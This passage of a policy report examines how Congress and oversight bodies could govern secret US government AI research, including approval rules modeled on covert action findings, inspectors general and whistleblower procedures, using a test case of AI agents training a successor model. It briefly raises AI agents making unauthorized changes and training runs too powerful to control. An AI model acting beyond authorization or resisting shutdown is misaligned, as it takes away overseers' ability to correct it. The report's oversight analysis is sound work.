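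Whether the section covers the test case depends on what counts as a use. Training a model might not be one. But putting AI agents to work on designing a successor is a way of using AI, so an agency that had never listed this use before might have to report it. The committee's own report describes the section as giving notice before "deployment," which suggests that the members were thinking about finished tools. A short addition would settle the question:

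> "Novel use" includes any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to have AI systems design or train a successor model. No agency may begin such work until 30 days after reporting it.

The section would also have to name the Energy Department's laboratories, because it now covers only intelligence agencies.

Section 703 would help an overseer check what AI agents had done. When writing new policy on the agents, the director would have to consider rules for monitoring them, logging their actions and reversing unauthorized changes. A required review would examine whether agencies can trace each action to a cleared person. The bill is meant to protect intelligence data, but the logs could also show whether agents had been doing AI research.

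The House Intelligence Committee has approved its own bill, which would significantly increase spending on access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The bill would also forbid agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees. This ban suggests that members do not fully trust the existing duty to keep them informed.

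### The change of majority in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then choose committee chairs, hire most of the staff and decide which hearings to hold. This matters for secret programs because the executive branch often ignores requests from the minority. A chair can usually issue or seek a subpoena, and can hold up a bill that an agency needs.

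The majority on a committee can block even the consideration of changes to a classified annex, as a dispute in May 2026 showed. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wanted to amend the Senate Intelligence Committee's annex because of secret activities that he found troubling. The Republican chair, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling 9 to 8 along party lines. Wyden replied that he had filed the amendments five days ahead and that he could not remember the committee refusing to consider an amendment before in more than 25 years. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the whole bill, partly because the annex supported the activities. People without access to the annex cannot judge whether the senators' objections to those activities were justified.

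With a Democratic majority, the committee could debate such amendments and might adopt them. Democrats could also try to pass the reporting clauses of the 2027 bills if Congress has not finished those bills by January 3, or add a research limit to the 2028 bills. They will have new information from the Pentagon's report on advanced AI, due on January 31, and from the yearly reports on special access programs, which follow soon afterward.

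But Democrats may not agree on what to do. In May most of the committee's Democrats voted for the intelligence bill, and members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. President Trump can veto a limit, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress has more leverage through funding, because an agency cannot continue a program indefinitely without it, though a president can refuse to sign a large defense bill over one clause. Members would then have to decide how long to leave the armed forces without a budget.

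The change of majority will not widen the group that learns about waived programs. The briefings will still go to the chairs and the senior minority members, who will exchange roles. A new chair may be more skeptical than the last but will still be unable to ask most colleagues or outside experts for advice, unless Congress changes the rules on who may attend.

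## Requiring approval before a high-risk AI project begins

A committee that hears of a training run after it starts can do little before the run ends. Under an approval rule, nobody may begin the project until a named official has signed for it. The United States already requires such a signature for covert action. It has also used a secret court to approve surveillance, and internal Pentagon reviews to approve autonomous weapons. As far as the public record shows, refusals have been rare in all three processes.

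### How a covert action gets approval

A covert action is an attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, no agency may carry one out until the president has signed a written finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In the finding, the president must name every agency that will take a significant part and disclose whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help. A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.

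In an emergency, the president may make a decision before signing a finding, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from this exception, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened.

The president normally sends the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the president may show it to only eight people: the four party leaders in Congress and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The other committee members then get a general description of the finding. Within 180 days, the president must either give them access to it or give the eight leaders new reasons for withholding it. The president can also delay notice until after the action begins, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion," a phrase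 the statute does not define.

The committees do not vote on a finding. The procedure is enforced mainly through a companion section, which forbids agencies to spend money on a covert action before the president has signed the finding. The ban covers appropriations and any other funds available to an agency, so an agency cannot avoid it by using a foreign donor's money.

Training a model in a laboratory is not a covert action, because it influences nothing abroad. If the CIA later used the model in a deniable cyber operation, the operation would need a presidential finding, but that requirement would apply only after the model already existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) confirms that the notice rules cover cyber capabilities used in this way.

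### The abuses that led to the statute

For most of the Cold War, presidents avoided signing anything that tied them to a CIA operation. When the Church Committee investigated the agency's assassination plots in 1975, it could not establish whether any president had approved them. Congress had begun to end this practice in December 1974, when it passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment after newspapers reported secret CIA efforts against Chile's elected government. The amendment required the president to find each operation important to national security and report it to Congress "in a timely fashion."

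In the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration exploited almost every gap in that rule. In November 1985, the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a finding. In December, President Reagan signed a finding meant to approve the shipment retroactively, which his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding for further missile transfers and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales almost ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. The Justice Department then argued in a legal opinion that the president had nearly unlimited discretion over what counted as timely notice.

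Informal promises worked no better. In 1984 the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed on reporting procedures with CIA director William Casey. In 1986 they signed an addendum promising advance notice when significant military equipment was to be supplied for the first time in an ongoing operation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they reportedly signed it several months after Reagan signed the January finding, which the committee still did not know about.

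Congress wrote the present statute in 1991. It requires presidential findings to be in writing, bans retroactive ones, and applies to every part of the government, including the White House staff who had run much of the Contra operation. An earlier bill before the Senate Intelligence Committee already contained the central requirement of a presidential finding. The version that the Senate passed in 1988 would also have required notice to Congress within 48 hours in all cases, but the House did not pass it. President George H.W. Bush promised to give notice within a few days but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. The 1991 law therefore tightened the rules for approving an operation but did not close the gap in the notice rules that had kept Congress uninformed.

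### Deeks's proposal for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a similar statute for security agencies' AI tools. It would apply to tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations if they were revealed. Her examples include systems that could start an armed conflict, use force on their own or lead directly to decisions to detain people. Both tests closely resemble factors in the covert action statute that determine when a change to an approved operation needs fresh notice.

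Under Deeks's proposal, the president would sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk AI tool. In it, the president would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use is necessary for national security, is lawful, and has benefits that outweigh the risks. Certain congressional committees would learn of the determination soon after the signing and then receive continuing reports on the tool's use, including significant failures. Deeks also suggests banning uses that are intended or highly likely to influence American politics, such as some deepfakes.

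Deeks offers a lighter version in which cabinet secretaries sign for their own departments. If Congress cannot agree on either version, she suggests in Just Security a law that only requires agencies to report on their use of national security AI. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports a lecture in which Deeks again recommended presidential approval, partly because people agree on procedures more easily than on what to forbid. That is a political advantage, but it also means that under her statute a president could approve anything lawful.

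Patel (2025) argues in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that notice laws are hard to apply to some AI systems. The laws are written for separate, identifiable actions, but a system that supports battlefield command may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Patel also doubts that members of Congress and their staff could evaluate the technical information if they got it.

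The first problem is smaller for a large training run, which a president can approve as one project because it has a start date, a budget and a reserved block of computers. Small-scale automated research is more like Patel's battlefield system, because agents may start hundreds of experiments a day, none important enough for a president to approve individually. The president would have to approve the whole program, with a limit on its computing and an end date.

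### What should trigger approval for research

Deeks's tests would probably not cover the laboratory in the test case. A model on an isolated cluster poses no obvious risk to life when training starts, and its sponsor could argue that disclosing it would only embarrass the government. A statute for research needs its own trigger for requiring approval, and each obvious candidate has problems.

Computing is the easiest thing to measure. If approval were required above 10^26 operations in a single run, the test case would need it, but the agents' small experiments would not, however many they ran. A limit on a laboratory's total AI computing over a year would cover those experiments, but it would also cover too much other work. About 8,000 H100 chips running continuously would pass 10^26 operations in a year, even if they spent most of that time answering analysts' questions.

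The laboratory could also start from a model that a company had already trained. Additional training might take one percent of the original computing and still make the model far better at research. California's SB 53 counts the earlier training toward its threshold. An approval rule that did the same would require the president's signature for even a minor adjustment to a frontier model.

A trigger based on automation would address the concern more directly. The reporting duty in Gillibrand's S. 4656, as published by the U.S. Congress, lists automated research "in national security domains" separately from automated research "toward increasingly powerful artificial systems." An approval rule for AI research can use only the second category. Agents that design a better radar antenna would fall only in the first, so they would not need approval under that rule.

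It is hard to decide how much automation should require approval. A rule that covers any use of AI would include every programmer with a coding assistant, but a laboratory could avoid a rule limited to research without human involvement by having an employee click "approve" before each experiment. It would be better to ask who chooses the experiments and judges the results, and to ignore approvals that take a few seconds. An overseer could check this against the experiment records, though some cases would be borderline.

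Training a successor is a clearer event, but "successor" is hard to define. A broad definition would cover a monthly update that fixes errors, while a narrow one would leave out a model that the laboratory describes as a specialized research tool. Neither would cover improvements that need no new model, such as better software for coordinating the agents.

Combining the triggers reduces these problems. Any run above 10^26 operations would need approval, whoever designed it. Below that, a second clause could cover automated research above a much lower floor:

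> The President must sign a determination before any agency may spend funds on a project that will use more than 10^24 operations in any 12 months and in which AI systems train a more capable general-purpose model, or choose or judge experiments meant to produce one. The determination must set the project's computing limit and end date. Brief human review of the systems' choices does not exempt a project.

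A floor of 10^24 operations, about what 250 H100 chips could do in 116 days, would exempt small academic-style studies while covering a serious program. The floor would need regular revision, since better methods and chips let a laboratory do more with the same amount of computing.

Some features of the covert action statute would also need to change. A training run that takes months does not need an emergency exception. Notice should come before the run, with a waiting period. The 180-day review of restricted notice comes too late. If the president told only eight leaders on the day training began, a 116-day run would finish 64 days before anyone had to reconsider the restriction.

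### Approval by a secret court

A court, rather than the president, could decide whether to approve a high-risk AI project. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has considered government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The chief justice selects its judges from the ordinary federal courts. Unlike a congressional committee, the court can issue binding orders, but it usually hears only the government's side.

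Staff lawyers at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court review draft surveillance applications, and the government often changes or withdraws weak ones before a judge rules. The number of rejections therefore understates the court's scrutiny. The court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 through 2012, and critics call it a rubber stamp. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months. Of the 1,614 applications in the judiciary's statistics for 2017, the court denied 26 in full and 50 in part, and modified 391.

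The court has had more trouble finding out whether agencies obey its orders. In 2006 it began approving the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, on the condition that analysts search only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that an automated system had been comparing new records with a watch list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Walton concluded that the limit on searches had never worked effectively. For about six months, the NSA had to get the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies.

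In 2011 another judge, John Bates, learned that a different NSA program was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He ruled that part of the program violated the Constitution, and the agency changed it. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. In both cases the judges acted firmly once they had the facts, but the agency took years to provide them.

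A court that approved AI research would depend on the laboratory in the same way, unless it had its own technical staff and direct access to the cluster's logs. Judges would also need a standard they could apply. They are used to deciding whether evidence shows that someone is probably a foreign agent, but not whether a successor model is worth the risk. Congress could give them narrower questions, such as whether the laboratory has set a computing limit, isolated the cluster and arranged for independent testing.

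When the government relies on an AI system in an application to the surveillance court, Deeks expects the court to ask about the system's training data, parameters and error rates. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply this information. Patel also points to a practice that could carry over to an AI court. Congress requires the government to review the surveillance court's novel or significant opinions for declassification, and outsiders have used the published parts to check how some secret programs work.

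### Rules the executive writes for itself

The executive branch can act faster than Congress and knows its own programs better. Patel quotes Deeks's observation that only the executive has so far imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. But the next president can cancel those rules.

President Biden's attempt to regulate the use of AI in national security lasted 19 months. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, told agencies in October 2024 to adopt AI faster but with safeguards. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact". For example, agencies could not remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. High-impact uses needed risk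 assessments, testing and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements. The memorandum also required yearly inventories of high-impact systems.

None of this placed limits on research. In fact, Biden told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when they built computing facilities, and ordered an Energy Department pilot project on training AI at frontier scale.

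Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance," according to the White House. It does not name the framework, but almost certainly rescinded it too, since the framework was the main guidance issued with NSM-25. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration's June directives as a shift toward caution after its earlier hands-off approach to AI companies. That may be right about companies, but for an agency's own research, NSPM-11 replaced one set of rules without a training limit with another.

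Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has lasted much longer. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. It requires two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before use, and two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give their approval at each. A limit on research needs an approval requirement before development. But formal development begins after much of the laboratory work, so a similar rule for AI would have to apply earlier, when a laboratory asks for computing time.

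NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A later secretary could not then drop the review alone. The committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would also add testing criteria and a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would extend the directive to software that plans missions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. Neither change would apply to the training of a general-purpose model.

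### Whether approval stops projects or protects them

Skeptics object that an approval procedure mostly gives risky projects legal cover. Officials who might have hesitated can cite the approval, and critics have to argue against a decision that someone senior has already made.

In 2023 the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision added a flowchart of the decisions a program must pass, which experts told the publication would help developers get through the process. As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the directive's senior review, and Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) found no sign that this had changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09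 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon will not discuss reviews of particular weapons. The directive may have discouraged engineers from proposing some weapons, but nobody outside the department can tell.

The phone records program is stronger evidence for the skeptics. Starting in 2001, the NSA ran it on the president's authority alone, a weak legal basis. The surveillance court approved it in 2006 and then renewed it about every 90 days, and officials defended it by saying that judges had repeatedly found it lawful. It ended in November 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it and months after an ordinary appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorized it. Court approval corrected some of the program's abuses and probably helped it survive.

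A broad approval can also cover things that nobody considered when signing it. Six days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain terrorists. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study found that his authorization did not mention interrogation, yet the CIA relied on it for its harsh interrogation program. An agency could extend an approval for "advanced computing research" in the same way.

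The covert action record is more mixed. Nobody has published a count of the findings that presidents refused to sign or withdrew after objections. Lawyers from several agencies also review draft findings, and the proposals they stop rarely become public. News organizations have reported a few cases, however. In 1983 they reported that the Reagan administration had dropped a CIA plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. In 2004 Time magazine reported that the George W. Bush administration had scaled back a plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, protested. These cases show that early notice can matter, but they are too few to suggest that it usually does.

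On balance, the skeptics are right that approvers rarely refuse, but an approval procedure can still change a project's terms and establish who is responsible for it, even if no project is refused. Investigators could not tell whether a president had ordered an assassination before Hughes-Ryan, but afterward they could identify what Reagan had signed and when, even though Poindexter had destroyed one of the documents.

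For AI research, Congress could rely less on the approver's willingness to refuse. It could forbid some projects, such as a run with no working way to shut it down, and let the president approve only the rest. Each approval could expire on a fixed date or when the project reached its computing limit. The funding ban would then resume automatically, and the president would have to sign again to let the agents continue.

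## Inspectors general and whistleblowers inside secret programs

People who work on a classified project are the most likely to notice that it has broken a research limit. They can legally report classified information to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. Inspectors general have written some of the most critical reports on secret American programs, but they cannot order a program to stop, and the president can fire them.

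### Appointment and powers

Congress created the first large group of inspectors general in the Inspector General Act of 1978, to audit agencies and look for fraud, waste and abuse. It gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after the agency's internal one had missed much of the Iran-Contra affair, and created one for the intelligence community as a whole in 2010. The NSA's director chose that agency's inspector general until a 2014 law changed the process.

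The president now nominates, and the Senate confirms, the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community. Each works under the general supervision of an agency head but also reports to Congress. Only the president can remove them, and the president must give Congress detailed written reasons 30 days beforehand.

The U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives the inspector general direct access to all records of the programs that the director of national intelligence oversees, and to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. An agency may not refuse access just because the material is classified or compartmented. The inspector general can subpoena companies and private individuals but not government agencies, which makes it hard to force an agency to comply. The Pentagon's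 inspector general can also subpoena testimony from people outside the government, and department policy requires the office to keep staff trained to examine special access programs.

The intelligence community's inspector general reports every six months on inquiries, serious problems and whether the office had full access to information. The inspector general must report especially serious problems immediately to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to tell the intelligence committees. The inspector general must also tell the committees immediately if the office has tried every alternative and still cannot get important documents.

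Hiring people who understand AI may be harder than getting access. The same statute caps an individual consultant's daily pay at the top rate for a senior civil servant, far below what leading AI researchers earn. The inspector general can avoid the cap by paying a company or university for a study, but the people doing the study would still need clearances and access to the program.

### The power to halt an inquiry

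The director of national intelligence can forbid the intelligence community's inspector general to start, continue or finish an inquiry if the director decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. Within seven days, the director must send the intelligence committees a classified statement of the reasons, and the inspector general may comment on it. The U.S. Code gives the CIA's director a similar power over that agency's inspector general, including the power to block subpoenas.

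The secretary of defense can halt inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general that require access to operational plans, intelligence and some other secrets. The inspector general then has 30 days to inform Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to explain the decision. If the secretary halted an inquiry on the first day of a 116-day training run, Congress might not receive the explanation until about day 60, just over halfway through the run.

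The energy secretary has no such power, because the 1978 act forbids agency heads to block an inspector general's work and makes no exception for the Energy Department. The laboratory in the test case would therefore be easier to investigate on a project for its own department than on one sponsored by the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

An inspector general's inquiry can endanger a spy or expose an ongoing operation, so it is reasonable for the agency head to have some power to halt it. An inquiry into a training run on an isolated cluster seldom poses those dangers. Congress could exempt inquiries into AI research from this power, or allow the agency head only to postpone interviews while investigators copy the computer logs.

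### The urgent concern procedure

Since 1998, intelligence employees and contractors have had a legal way to send classified complaints to Congress. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern," which can be a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress about such an activity; or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count.

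| Step | Deadline | Possible cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The employee gives the inspector general a complaint | None | The employee fears reprisal, or the inspector general's staff lack access to the program |
| The employee confirms the intention to tell Congress, and the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days | The agency is slow to provide records |
| The inspector general sends the complaint to the director, who forwards it to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The director disputes that the procedure applies |
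| If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee asks the director how to contact the committees securely | None | The director does not answer |

The fastest version of the procedure can take up to 21 days after the employee confirms the intention to tell Congress. Complaints at the NSA can take longer because, under the U.S. Code, its inspector general has seven days to pass them to the Pentagon's inspector general. The employee may tell committee members that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it contains. Courts cannot review the actions of the director or the inspector general at any stage.

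### Two complaints that stalled

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire consulted the Justice Department instead of forwarding it within seven days. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concludes that the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so Maguire did not have to forward the complaint.

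Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed. Maguire delivered it on September 25, about three weeks late, after the dispute had become public. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him, and he fired Atkinson in April 2020. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The Justice Department therefore has much less room to overrule an inspector general, but courts still do not review a director's failure to meet the deadline.

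A later complaint stalled at the last step in the table. The complainant alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. In June 2025 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true but could not tell whether they were credible. Days later, Johnson concluded from new evidence that the first allegation was not credible. The complainant still had the right to go to Congress, and on June 6 had asked the director, Tulsi Gabbard, for security instructions.

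*Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Johnson's office, and then that of her successor, Christopher Fox, asked for those instructions at least monthly. The eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings did not see the complaint until early February 2026. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, complained in a February 24 letter (Senator Warner's office, 2026) that Gabbard had still not given the whistleblower any instructions. Her office had also refused to show them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

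Gabbard's lawyer argued that the statute sets no deadline for the instructions. The complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit, conceded that this might be technically correct but accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. CBS News reported that she denied mishandling the complaint and accused Warner of lying. Fox blamed, among other things, the complaint's complicated classification, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

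The complaint may have been weak. PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* reported that Fox would not have found it urgent himself, though he kept his predecessor's decision. But the direct route is meant to let Congress judge complaints that the inspector general doubts, and this complainant waited almost eight months for the leaders to see the complaint. The laboratory in the test case could have finished two consecutive training runs in that time.

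### A researcher who reports a forbidden training run

Suppose an intelligence agency sponsors the project in the test case, and Congress has banned training runs above 10^26 operations unless the president approves them. A researcher who works for the laboratory's contractor sees from the cluster's schedule that a run will pass the limit, and finds no approval on file. Ten days into the run, the researcher files a complaint and confirms that they intend to tell Congress.

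This complaint would be strong because it alleges a violation of law that investigators can check. They could compare the number of chips and the planned running time with the limit and ask for the approval document. If everyone met the deadlines, the committees would have the complaint by day 31, with 85 days of training left. If the ban carried criminal penalties, the inspector general would also have to report the suspected crime to the attorney general.

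Without such a law, the researcher would have to show that the project was a serious problem or abuse. The laboratory could reply that the researcher disagreed with a policy of building more powerful AI, and the definition of an urgent concern excludes policy disagreements. The complaint would be stronger if officials had lied to Congress, for example by describing the project as weather modeling. The researcher could also cite the requirement in Trump's June 2026 memorandum that AI adopted by national security agencies be controllable. But an urgent concern covers violations of a "law or Executive order," and lawyers could dispute whether a memorandum qualifies.

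The procedure might not apply at all if the project were ordinary weapons research, because an urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity or a related reprisal. The researcher could still complain to the Energy Department's inspector general, but the 21-day timetable would not apply. Two sentences in a research limit could close both gaps:

> A suspected violation of this Act is an urgent concern, whichever agency sponsors the project. If the congressional committees that oversee the project have not received a complaint within 21 days after the employee confirms the intention to report it, work on the project must stop until they do.

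An agency would object that one mistaken employee could interrupt important research, but it could avoid this by delivering the employee's complaint on time.

### What inspectors general found in secret programs

The CIA inspector general's 2004 review of detention and interrogation shows how much an internal investigator can find. Inspector General John Helgerson began it in January 2003, after CIA managers told his office that a prisoner had died and that interrogators had threatened another with a gun and a power drill. His staff interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed over 38,000 pages of documents.

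In May 2004 Helgerson reported that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times and that their technique differed from the one Justice Department lawyers had approved. He found that the program had produced useful intelligence but that the effect of the harsh methods was hard to measure. The CIA's director suspended those methods within weeks, and the agency resumed some of them that summer with new approvals. Leaders of the intelligence committees received the review in 2004, long before the Senate began its own study of the program. The public did not get a detailed version until August 2009, and it had many redactions.

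The inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly wrote the 2009 report on warrantless surveillance. Congress ordered it in 2008, almost three years after the program became public. The inspectors general found that the White House had relied on a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, for its early legal opinions, and that excessive secrecy had kept colleagues from catching flaws in them. Intelligence officials struggled to name cases in which the surveillance had been decisive, though some considered it valuable.

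The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo and four other important former officials declined to be interviewed. The NSA's inspector general was not allowed to know about the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. Helgerson, by contrast, could start his review of the CIA program early because managers came to him.

Published audits of defense and intelligence AI have been much narrower. In June 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department lacked a reliable way to count its AI projects. Some military units and contractors had also failed to use strong passwords, produce system activity reports or check for unusual behavior. An overseer would need those reports to establish what AI agents had done. A 2022 evaluation covered contract management in Project Maven, which uses AI to identify objects in drone video. No published audit appears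 to have examined whether an agency was training a model too powerful to control, and auditors would have had no legal limit to check such a model against.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Defense and Energy departments. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or detailed reasons that the law requires. By June 2026 he had dismissed nearly 20, and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026).

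Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give the required notice and fire them again 30 days later. Under that reasoning, the notice rule can only delay a dismissal, and a president who ignores it may face no practical consequence.

The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has also lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024, and inspectors general are issuing fewer oversight reports, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026), which describes a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. A smaller office can still investigate a complaint that arrives with evidence, but it is less likely to find a hidden training run through a routine audit.

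### The June 2026 hearing

On June 24, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a closed hearing on whether the intelligence community's inspector general was effective. The unclassified testimony, Inspector General Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026), describes agencies that "delay, deter, deny" when his investigators ask for information. His office cannot look directly at an agency's files because each agency controls its own computer systems, staff and records. The office received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years, and Fox found "systemic delays" in how it had handled them.

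In January 2026, for example, Fox asked an intelligence agency for records about its investigation of employees in the director's office. The agency's inspector general told Fox's investigator that it had no relevant documents, although it had begun reviewing the same matter eight days earlier. At the 14-day deadline, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence to judge the complaint. To judge a complaint about AI research, his staff would also have to understand training code and experiment records within those 14 days.

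Fox was asking Congress for more power, so he had a reason to choose dramatic examples. Committee members also heard classified details that the public did not. But the delay in the complaint about Gabbard supports his general point. Fox also asked for explicit power to inspect every system, with no exception for new technologies or compartments. For AI research, that power would be more useful than his main request, for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers.

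Those investigators could help if a laboratory manager deleted logs or lied about a training run. Fox said his office once waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute an employee who had bought illegal gun parts. However, power over individual suspects would not help when an agency refuses to open a compartment, as long as the statute still bars subpoenas to agencies.

### Whistleblower provisions in the 2027 bills

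Two weeks before the hearing, the House committee's chair, Rick Crawford, had introduced the *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026*, which would provide the law enforcement powers. In July the committee included them in its 2027 intelligence bill, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

Section 306 of the Senate committee's bill addresses the delay that held up the complaint about Gabbard. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, an employee would no longer have to wait for the director's instructions if none arrived within seven days of the employee's notice. This would limit the lawful wait, which now has no maximum, to about three weeks. The employee would still have to protect the secrets, so the committees would need to provide a secure room and a cleared person to talk to. The section changes the procedures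 for the CIA and the intelligence community's inspector general but not the separate Pentagon procedure, so an NSA employee would benefit only by taking the complaint to an office the section covers.

Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the section but pointed out that whistleblowers must still let the director see their complaints, even if they fear retaliation from that director. He proposed an amendment to add protections that the Senate Intelligence Committee had approved in earlier years. The committee rejected it 9 to 8 on party lines, according to the committee's own account. The Democrats who supported the amendment will be in the majority from January 2027.

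### Independence and removal

There are good reasons to let a president remove an inspector general, because these officials can read almost any secret, and a biased or incompetent one could damage people and programs with little accountability. In a 2026 statement from her office, ODNI, Gabbard accused Atkinson of exceeding his authority over the Ukraine complaint by ignoring Justice Department guidance and relying on second-hand testimony. If she was right, the president needed some way to replace him. But Atkinson had followed a procedure meant for complaints that powerful people want to suppress, and the president who fired him was the subject of the complaint.

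Officials can also weaken an inspector general without removing anyone. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office after it issued critical reports, and Helgerson agreed to changes in how it worked. In May 2025 Gabbard placed an adviser in the intelligence community inspector general's office who still reported to her, according to a Washington Post story that Whistleblower Aid quotes. Her spokeswoman replied that the adviser had found evidence of political bias in the office.

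Inspectors general can be useful even though the president has the power to fire them. Helgerson investigated a program that the president supported, and Fox, a Trump appointee, kept pressing for instructions that would help a complaint against Trump's director reach Congress. But because of that power, inspectors general are least dependable when the president personally wants a project to continue, which could easily be true of a secret effort to build the most powerful AI system in the world.

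Congress could try to let presidents fire inspectors general only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to remove officials, so such a law might not survive. It would be safer to protect the inquiry instead of the person leading it. Existing law already helps by normally putting the inspector general's deputy in charge after a vacancy. A research limit could add a duty to send evidence out of the agency:

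> Within three days after the President removes or suspends an inspector general, the office shall give the congressional committees that oversee the project a list of its open inquiries under this Act and copies of the evidence it has collected.

The president could still choose a new inspector general, but the committees would already have the training logs.

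## Independent review boards with security clearances

A president can take control of an inspector general's office by firing one person. A board is supposed to be harder to control, because its members come from both parties and their terms end in different years. Two American boards have long records of reviewing secret programs: the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which reviews safety at nuclear weapons plants, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programs. Each board had one member left by the end of 2025.

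British judges can refuse to approve surveillance warrants, while Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine almost any secret program but cannot stop one.

| | DNFSB (US) | PCLOB (US) | Judicial commissioners (Britain) | NSIRA (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
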